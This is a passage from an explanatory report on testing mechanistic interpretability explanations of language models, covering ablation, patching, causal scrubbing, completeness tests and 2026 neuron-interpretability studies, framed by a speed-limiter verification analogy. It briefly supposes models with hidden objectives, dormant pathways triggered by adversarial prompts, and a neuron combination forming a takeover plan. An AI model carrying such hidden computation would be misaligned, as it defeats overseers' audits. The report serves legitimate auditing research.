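The method left about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each fragment. The method also covers attention, which an attribution graph holds fixed. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers found 14 pieces that still predict the bracket when all the others are removed. But the prediction fails if a search restores other pieces in the most damaging amounts. When the researchers pruned the graph for the shorter text "< u" against such a search, 162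 pieces remained.

### One prompt and a whole behaviour

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one output, whereas a requirement usually concerns a kind of behaviour. Explanations of single prompts are hard to combine into an explanation of that behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each graph might correctly include a feature that promotes "during", yet no single feature represents the general rule.

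Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each text in the training data has its own component, which reproduces the model's output on that text and no other. Every text then has a short, accurate explanation, but together the components are only a lookup table, which doesn't show how the model handles a new text. Testing combinations of components guards against this. If one set of components explains text A and another explains text B, the two sets together must still give the right output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their own decomposition passes this test well enough for them to build up an account of the whole model.

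Transcoders offer a different way to generalise, because part of the connection between two features has the same weight on every prompt. In principle, these weights form a single diagram for all inputs. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect.

Ameisen and colleagues avoided most of this interference by studying only additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which allow 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer. Another uses features that respond to a final 6 and a final 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95. Because the researchers could check each feature on every problem, they found that they had mislabelled some from example texts. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends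 in 5", but it responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9, not to other pairs such as 7 and 8.

### The graph beside the speed limiter's design

An attribution graph has some of what an engineer expects from a design. It contains parts, connections with numerical strengths and a proposed role for each part. Researchers from several laboratories, writing on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, compare models with living organisms, whose mechanisms also arose without anyone programming them. An anatomical drawing similarly shows what connects to what and what each organ probably does.

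The speed limiter's design also includes a formula, T × (89 − v) / 3, from which a reviewer can work out that a van with a reading of 88 km/h gets a third of its full torque. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone, because a connection records how strongly one node influenced another on one occasion, not the rule that relates them. A list of neurons with labels has the same limitation.

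The graph for the 1711 sentence also lacks conditions of use. The limiter's design allows for a known sensor error, but the graph doesn't indicate how large an error to allow for or how far someone can change the sentence before other features take over. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which becomes less accurate further from that point.

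A designer would also write down what happens when something goes wrong, but a graph normally includes only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore omits the features for declining, although their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Researchers found these features by comparing such prompts with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they had to suspect a second path existed before they could look for it.

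Finally, the limiter's rule applies to every reading between 86 and 89 km/h, including readings that no test produced. The addition study comes closest to covering every case, because researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 problems. Open-ended text has no complete list of inputs, so they label features from samples.

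## How an extracted mechanism is tested against the model

An attribution graph or a list of labelled neurons is a hypothesis about how a model works. To test it, researchers run the model, overwrite some of its activations partway through, let the later layers compute from the altered values, and compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts. They can read and change every activation and repeat a run as often as they like.

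### Switching parts off

Ablation replaces the activations of part of a model with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or that part's average over many inputs. Suppose an explanation attributes a model's preference for "are" after "The parents" to a circuit of 200 neurons. If the explanation is right, the preference should largely disappear when researchers ablate the circuit and remain when they ablate everything else.

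Barez and colleagues express the two predictions as scores for necessity and sufficiency. If the preference is 4 in the intact model and 1 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the preference is 3 with only the circuit left, its sufficiency is 3/4 = 0.75. The explanation would be refuted if the circuit scored no better than 200 random neurons. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

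Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers ablate attention heads, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that differs between inputs. Removing a part may therefore change little even if it does important work in the intact model. Setting a part's output to zero can also produce a misleadingly strong effect, because zero may never occur in normal use and the later layers may simply be reacting to an unfamiliar value.

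### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model, which avoids artificial values. Researchers write a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs only in the relevant detail. For example, both prompts might end at "Mrs", with "Mrs Dalloway" mentioned earlier in the clean prompt and "Mrs Ramsay" in the corrupted one. If an attention head carries the name forward, copying its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run should make the model give "Dalloway" a higher probability than "Ramsay".

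Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual score:

ρ = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference for "Dalloway" over "Ramsay" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, then ρ = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A score near zero is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because another route may carry the same information, or the clean value may not work with the corrupted activations around it. A score near one shows that the head can restore the name, but other heads may also be able to. The score can also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and which metric they choose.

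### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of what part of a model does also implies which differences between inputs that part ignores. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests this implication, for example on a model that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the model checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Researchers could then run the model on "(())" but replace that part's activation with the one it has on "))((", which also contains two of each. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "balanced".

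Researchers replace the activation of every part that the hypothesis covers with one drawn at random from inputs that should be interchangeable under the hypothesis. If a part supposedly plays no role, its replacement can come from any input. If the model's performance drops, some replaced activation carried information that the hypothesis left out. The score is the share of performance that remains.

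A vague hypothesis passes more easily than a precise one. For example, a hypothesis that treats the whole model as a single indivisible part permits no replacements, so the test cannot refute it. The test score therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the hypothesis rules out.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tests the prediction that the model's output will stay the same. Causal abstraction, whose theory Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction*, also tests predictions about how the output will change. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to some of the model's activations, make the same change in both, and compare the outputs.

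Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes the subtotal a + b and then adds c. For 1 + 2 + 3 the subtotal is 3, and for 4 + 5 + 6 it is 9. If researchers replace the first sum's subtotal with the second's, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. They then copy the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first. If the model answers 12, the explanation has passed a demanding test, since 12 is the right answer to neither sum. If it still answers 6, those activations do not hold the subtotal that the model uses. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree.

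A failed test may mean only that researchers tested the wrong matches. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that this can miss a structure the model does have. Newer methods search for the best match automatically, which creates a different risk. Critics of one such method warned that the swaps may activate dormant pathways, in which case the explanation would misdescribe how the model normally works (summarised in Méloux, Portet and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). The method's defenders replied that its explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour.

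### The completeness test

These experiments mostly examine the parts that an explanation names. The completeness test examines the parts it omits. Zhao defines it in terms of an explanation and a measure of one behaviour, and in practice it takes five steps:

1. Choose the behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, and a number that measures it.
2. List the internal variables that belong to the explanation.
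3. Choose a baseline distribution, for example the activations that the model has on unrelated prompts.
4. Run the model on each input, and replace every variable outside the explanation with a sample from the baseline.
5. Compare the result with the intact model, and with a run in which all the variables come from the baseline.

If the measure is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with baseline values everywhere, and 3.3 when only the parts named in the explanation keep their original values, then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 80 per cent of the behaviour remains. This figure is an average, so it could mean that 80 per cent of the effect remains on every input, or that all of it remains on 80 per cent of inputs and none on the rest.

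The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues' 14 components for the closing bracket passed when the other components were removed, but failed when the others were set to their most damaging values.

Passing shows that the explanation is approximately complete for one behaviour, one set of inputs and one baseline. For example, an explanation of the speed limiter that omits the hidden service mode would score 100 per cent on ordinary drives, because the mode is inactive. Zhao warns that models may likewise have pathways that become active only on adversarial or unusual prompts, and recommends adding prompts designed to expose them.

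An explanation can also contain too much, and completeness tests can't detect this because the full model passes all of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* therefore adds statistical tests of whether a circuit is minimal and whether the behaviour is localised in it, and applies them to six published circuits.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Results from different methods are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often report selected examples and leave out failures and simple baselines. They propose judging every method on five dimensions.

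| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Gap between predicted and measured effect |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of performance recovered |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase? | Similarity of the features found in separate training runs |
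| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Effect on the behaviour compared with effects on control behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Attribution faithfulness concerns only the scores that a method assigns, so it is narrower than faithfulness in the sense of describing the computation a model performs. If a method gives a neuron a score of 0.6, but ablating the neuron lowers the model's preference by only 0.2, the error is 0.4.

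The survey recommends reporting all five, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe the model. It also acknowledges that its pass marks may lack a theoretical basis, that studies with human subjects are slow and expensive, and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. In the van's design, the requirement and the known sensor error determined how much error was acceptable. The survey doesn't link its dimensions to a requirement, so an engineer would have to do that.

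### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate values, so they describe different mechanisms.

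The network was small enough for the researchers to list its possible circuits, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for matching activations. Both algorithms fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways.

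When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation.

These networks differ greatly from a language model, and XOR has only four logical inputs, so it rules out few explanations. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once, so more complex behaviour may leave fewer. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

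Conflicting explanations also arise in ordinary research. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed apparently valid but incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, and give most weight to three. An explanation should be simple. It should fit the data its makers had and also predict data they had not seen. And it should be hard to vary, meaning that it can't be adjusted to fit each new counterexample without becoming more complicated or less accurate.

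In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) prefer the most concise explanation that meets a minimum standard of faithfulness. The standard requires the description of each part to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the part's function to within a stated error. For the van, "reduces torque near the limit" would fail, whereas T × (89 − v) / 3 would pass. Conciseness may not settle every case. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different mechanism.

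### No unique list of features

The parts may not be unique either. Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a model's canonical features, a complete and unique list of features that can't be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report evidence against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By combining features from autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that the autoencoders' lists of features were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many directions split into combinations of features from a smaller list. For instance, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge might be a sum of "bridge" and "San Francisco".

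Part of the ambiguity comes from the training data. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together, training an autoencoder only to rebuild activations provides no evidence for separating them. Leask and colleagues conclude that autoencoders may still be useful, and that researchers can choose the dictionary size to suit the task. The list of parts in a recovered design therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the analyst chose.

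### High scores for a model that has learned nothing

A good label score can also be an artefact. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It also tests autoencoders trained on copies of those models whose learned weights were replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model labelled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, using example passages. It then judged, from the label alone, whether marked word fragments in other passages activated the feature.

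The label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar between trained and randomised versions. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word fragment, and the label scores fell almost to chance.

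A likely reason is that text already has sparse structure, which even a random network passes on. A feature that is active only on the word "bridge" is easy to label, and even an untrained network can have one. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the variety of word fragments that activated each feature. In the trained models, this variety increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few fragments.

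The result concerns label scores and reconstruction error. It does not undermine ablation or patching, which measure effects on a behaviour that the trained model has and the randomised one lacks. Heap and colleagues propose running every evaluation on a null model as well, such as a randomised copy, and trusting a score only as far as the two results differ. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with randomly chosen parts, which serves the same purpose. Such baselines can expose artefacts of the text or the architecture, but they cannot show which of two explanations is correct when both beat the baseline. For example, all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network described a trained network, so comparing that network with a randomised copy would not show which interpretation was correct.

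### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that the field lacks agreed rules for moving from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism. They draw their principles from neuroscience, where researchers have long faced the same problem.

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. For example, models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by removing it and checking whether later computations change.

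Showing that a part matters does not show what it does. When neuroscientists suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss also disrupts other regions, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. Hu and colleagues want researchers to identify a part's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should not.

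Knowing each part's role is not enough to know how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor area recovers after researchers briefly silence that half, but not after they silence both. Neither half is indispensable by itself because each can restore the other, which testing one part at a time would not reveal.

On this view, the choice of unit for an explanation is itself a hypothesis. Individual autoencoder features can change from one training run to the next while the wider subspaces they occupy stay the same, and a circuit's algorithm can persist while different components carry it out. An explanation at the more stable level would make a more dependable design. The paper offers no new experiment and no pass mark, but its distinctions help an engineer see which claim a test supports. For instance, a successful ablation supports the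 claim that a part matters in the tested case, but not that it computes the speed.

### Whether a design has to be unique

One reply to the problem of multiple explanations is that verification does not need a unique design. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. In the two-step check, an engineer can use any design that stays within the error ε of the model on every input in X and satisfies the requirement. Either XOR formula would work for a requirement about the network's output, because the two formulas agree on every input.

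The candidate explanations would not work equally well for a requirement about the inside of the model, such as "no hidden objective", because they describe the inside differently. The choice between them also matters to an engineer who wants to repair a part, because they locate that part in different places.

The reply fails more seriously on inputs outside the test set. Suppose engineers have tested the van only with both sensors working, and have recovered two designs, one that keeps the higher reading and one that keeps the lower. Both match the code in every test, but only the first still limits the speed when a sensor fails and reads zero. Their agreement in the tests was no evidence about this case. Explanations of language models have the same problem, because researchers check them on a sample of prompts, not on every input in X. Researchers also can't list all the candidate explanations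 of a large model, so in practice "every candidate" means every candidate somebody has found.

Disagreement between candidates is useful, though, because it shows where to test next. An engineer who compares the two designs will see that they predict different behavior when the sensor readings differ, and can unplug a sensor to find out which design the code follows. But if both designs omit the service mode, comparing them gives no reason to send the workshop signal.

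## How much of a large language model has been explained

Researchers can confirm a mechanism with every available test and still have explained only a small part of the model. An engineer applying the two-step check needs to know how much has been explained, because any computation missing from the design still runs when people use the model. Researchers usually report this as a percentage. It may be the share of units that have a description, of variation in activations that an explanation reconstructs, of performance that remains when the explanation replaces the part of the model it describes, or of prompts whose computation someone has traced. An explanation can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

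### Four kinds of percentage

The share of units described is the number of neurons or features with a description, divided by the total number. It counts every unit equally, however little the unit affects the output, and it depends on what researchers accept as a description. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but nobody knows how many features a model has, so the 16 million features OpenAI extracted from GPT-4 in 2024 cannot be converted into a share of the total. Even within one dictionary, it is unclear whether the total should include features that never become active, which made up most of Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

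For methods that rebuild activations, such as sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues define the unexplained variance as

UV = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the list of activations at a word fragment, ĥ is the rebuilt version, h̄ is the average list, and E is the average over inputs. If the average squared distance is 100 between the activations and h̄, and 10 between the activations and their rebuilt versions, UV is 0.1 and the explanation accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. If the dictionary lacks a feature that is active on one fragment in a million, and the omission adds 25 to the squared error there, UV rises by only 0.00000025. That rise is too small to notice, even if the feature triggers the model's most harmful behaviour.

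For performance, the survey gives a formula for loss recovery:

LR = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

L_original is the intact model's loss. L_reconstructed is the loss when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, and L_ablated is the loss when zeros, averages or noise replace them. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0 nats, LR is 3.8 / 4.0 = 95 per cent. If a gentler ablation raises the loss only to 3.0, LR is 0.8 / 1.0 = 80 per cent, although the rebuilt activations are the same and still raise the loss by 0.2 nats. A reader therefore cannot compare two LR scores without knowing how each laboratory ablated the model.

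How much of the model the researchers replace also matters. Many scores come from replacing a single layer and leaving the rest of the model intact. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neuron blocks in every layer of a small model in 2025, the resulting model matched the original's predictions only about half the time.

The survey's closest measure to the share of prompts traced is behavioural coverage:

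Coverage(S, B) = the share of prompts x in B for which |s(S, x)| ≥ τ

S is the set of parts that researchers have identified, and B is a set of prompts that produce the behaviour. The effect s(S, x) is the change in the behaviour when they ablate S on prompt x, and τ is the smallest change they count. If τ is 0.5 and the effect is at least that large on eight prompts out of ten, coverage is 80 per cent. But a prompt counts as covered even if ablation lowers the model's preference only from 4.0 to 3.5, which would mean that unidentified parts produce most of the behaviour. A stricter count would include only prompts for which a person can trace how the model gets from the words to the answer, as with the graph for "DAG". That count would depend on the person's judgement and on who chose the prompts.

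### Neurons with one main job

In 2023, researchers could explain only a small share of the neurons they studied. An OpenAI project that used a language model to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Results like these led much of the field to sparse autoencoders.

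Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field drew the wrong conclusion. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

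Poles exist because a neuron in a model like Qwen multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the neuron block, g and u are the neuron's weights, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation a is about −5.7. The same neuron's activation can be strongly positive on other text. A complete design needs a description of both the positive and negative sides, which are called the neuron's poles.

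Cammarata blames the poor results of 2023 on weak tools, flawed architectures and examples that researchers misread, including some he had helped to publish. The most famous is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers cited it as evidence for superposition, in which a model packs unrelated things into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. This is good evidence for his reading, because nobody would have predicted the pool tables or the dobermann exception from the description "cats and cars".

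He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he estimates that 99 to 100 per cent are in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to cars in general, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

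Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds related meanings during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense in hindsight, but a reviewer who had only the description "detects iy" would not expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself". A design may therefore need several entries for a neuron that has one job in Cammarata's sense.

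### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90

Coverage of the essay often compared the old figure with the new one. In *I Can See Everything*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers the work a solid contribution but objects that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not an "apples-to-apples" comparison. The two figures concern different models, units and criteria. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, for which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools.

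| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Basis | 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 | Preliminary audits |
| Criterion | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7 per cent | About 70 per cent | About 90 per cent |

The first two columns cover the same model, but the tools and the criterion both changed, so nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the rise comes from better explanations and how much from a looser standard. To separate the two, researchers would have to apply the 2023 measure to the new descriptions, or the 2026 criterion to the old ones. The sample size is adequate, because a random sample of 500 gives the share to within about four percentage points. The difference between 70 and 90 per cent is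 hard to interpret for the same reason, and might also reflect a difference between an old model and a recent one.

The criterion is also the main point of dispute. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Others were more enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history.

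Cammarata concedes part of the criticism in a footnote, where he says the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump, and weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent, though the samples are small. He included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

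His point that related meanings matter less than unrelated ones is reasonable for a scientist studying how networks learn. But an engineer whose requirement concerns Trump needs to know that the neuron also responds to the hats, and how strongly, because the requirement may not cover them.

The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent is also large in absolute terms. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 40,000 to 80,000 of them would have no description. How much those poles affect whether the model meets a requirement depends on what they do, which a count doesn't measure.

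### Predicting a neuron from its description

A stricter test of a description is whether someone can predict the neuron's activity from the description alone. Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 10 November 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment through only a few of its many blocks of neurons.

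The researchers first tested how many activations the model needs. In each run they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.0 nats, for example, would rise to about 2.06, lowering the typical probability of the correct next fragment by about 6 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest positive activations, above its 97th percentile, and its strongest negative ones, below its 3rd.

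The researchers silenced different neurons in each run, and a neuron that is weak on one text may be strong on the next, so the result does not show that 92 per cent of the model's neurons are unnecessary. It reduces how much an explanation of one run has to cover, but it does not mean that 92 per cent of the model has been explained. The remaining 7.8 per cent of activations still need explaining.

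The average can also hide concentrated damage. A rise of 0.058 nats could mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that 99 predictions in 100 stay the same and the other loses 5.8 nats, which makes the correct fragment about 330 times less likely. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which arise when both of a neuron's factors are negative. These are usually small, so ranking activations by strength alone seems to discard something necessary for reasoning.

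Tigges and colleagues offer a partial answer to the dispute about what counts as one meaning. They accept that whether a neuron is called "polysemantic" can depend on how one defines a concept, so they group a neuron's activations by what the neuron does in the model. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then cluster these small circuits into modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one whose effect far outweighs the rest, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" is an adequate description for typical performance, but the rare mode would be the important one for a requirement about severe weather warnings.

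AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only those descriptions, another model, the judge, could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado rarely looks like a random one. Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995.

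The judge also simulated neurons' activations one word fragment at a time. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss, and putting simulated activations in its place undoes some of that increase. For high activations, the simulations undid 73 per cent of the increase that could be undone. For example, if ablation adds 0.10 nats and at most 0.08 of that is recoverable, a simulation that undoes 0.058 scores about 73 per cent. This test is much closer to what step one of the check requires, because it turns an English sentence into activations and compares their effect with that of the originals. But the score covers the neuron's strong activations, and it does not show how the model would perform if simulations replaced all its neurons at once.

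Finally, the judge wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a body of text containing 10 billion word fragments. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely summarised known examples. It is good evidence that the descriptions are right about what a neuron responds to most, but weaker evidence that they include everything else it responds to, since someone who knew only the description would not think to write about tornadoes.

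All these results also depend on the texts the researchers used. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents these were, and lists others that would make a harder test, including gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), developers' system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, the predictions of a person who has only read the prompt.

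### What a neuron adds to the output

A description of what makes a neuron fire covers only half of its role, because the neuron also affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) concentrates on that effect. Shone and Dunlap are both at Anthropic, where Shone did the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their post re-examines three objections that had turned researchers away from neurons: a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept may change from layer to layer, and a model seems to spread each fact over many neurons.

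Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes "John" more likely when it fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. The automatic description of when it fires does not mention John, so a design that contained only this description would omit the neuron's effect.

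Shone and Dunlap read these directions with the J-lens. Barez and colleagues explain that this method estimates, over many prompts, how a small change in one layer affects the last layer, and translates the result into the word fragments that become more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it is not comparable with Cammarata's 90 per cent. If that rate held everywhere, up to about 50 of 5,000 neurons active at one word fragment would add two unrelated concepts at once.

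The lens works with individual word fragments, so a concept that takes several, such as "photoperiodism", may show up only as "photo". It is also noisy in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its results were most informative between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model. A low rate of unrelated concepts is therefore most convincing for the middle of a model.

On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This would help an engineer assemble a design, because a direction labelled "John" in one layer could keep that label in another. Otherwise, the engineer would need a separate dictionary for each layer and a way to translate between them.

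Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This is encouraging for a reviewer who wants to know where an answer came from. It is less helpful for a reviewer who has to show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because they have to find every route to it, and silencing one neuron at a time would have little effect.

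### Combinations of neurons, and attention

Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what each neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone, but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and many computations involve far more than two neurons. Nobody can review all of these combinations, however good the descriptions of individual neurons are.

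The same is true of a speed limiter, on a smaller scale. An accurate description of each sensor, the torque limit and the engine would not include the fact that the code keeps the lower of two readings, because that is a fact about how the parts work together. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues trace around each neuron supply some of this information, and Arora and colleagues obtained more by tracing whole behaviours through neurons. Both methods identify the combinations that occur on the texts researchers chose.

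Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could plausibly be doing. He finds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. In passages that thezvi quotes, he suggests that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about most, though he calls the strongest version of this highly speculative. He considers "deception" only a useful starting frame, because the behaviour probably arises from smaller building blocks that researchers will discover only by looking. If he is right, nobody can settle how to connect a requirement about deception to a model's parts until most of those parts have been described.

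The figures from autumn 2026 also cover only neurons, not the attention heads that determine which earlier words reach them. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues covers attention, but they applied it to a model with 67 million parameters, while Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion.

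## What the unexplained part of a model could do

An engineer who wants to use an explanation of a model as its design needs to know whether the residual, the computation the explanation leaves out, could make the model break a requirement. Explaining more of the model shrinks the residual, but no method has yet eliminated it, so the engineer also needs a way to judge computation that nobody has described.

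### Where the residual comes from

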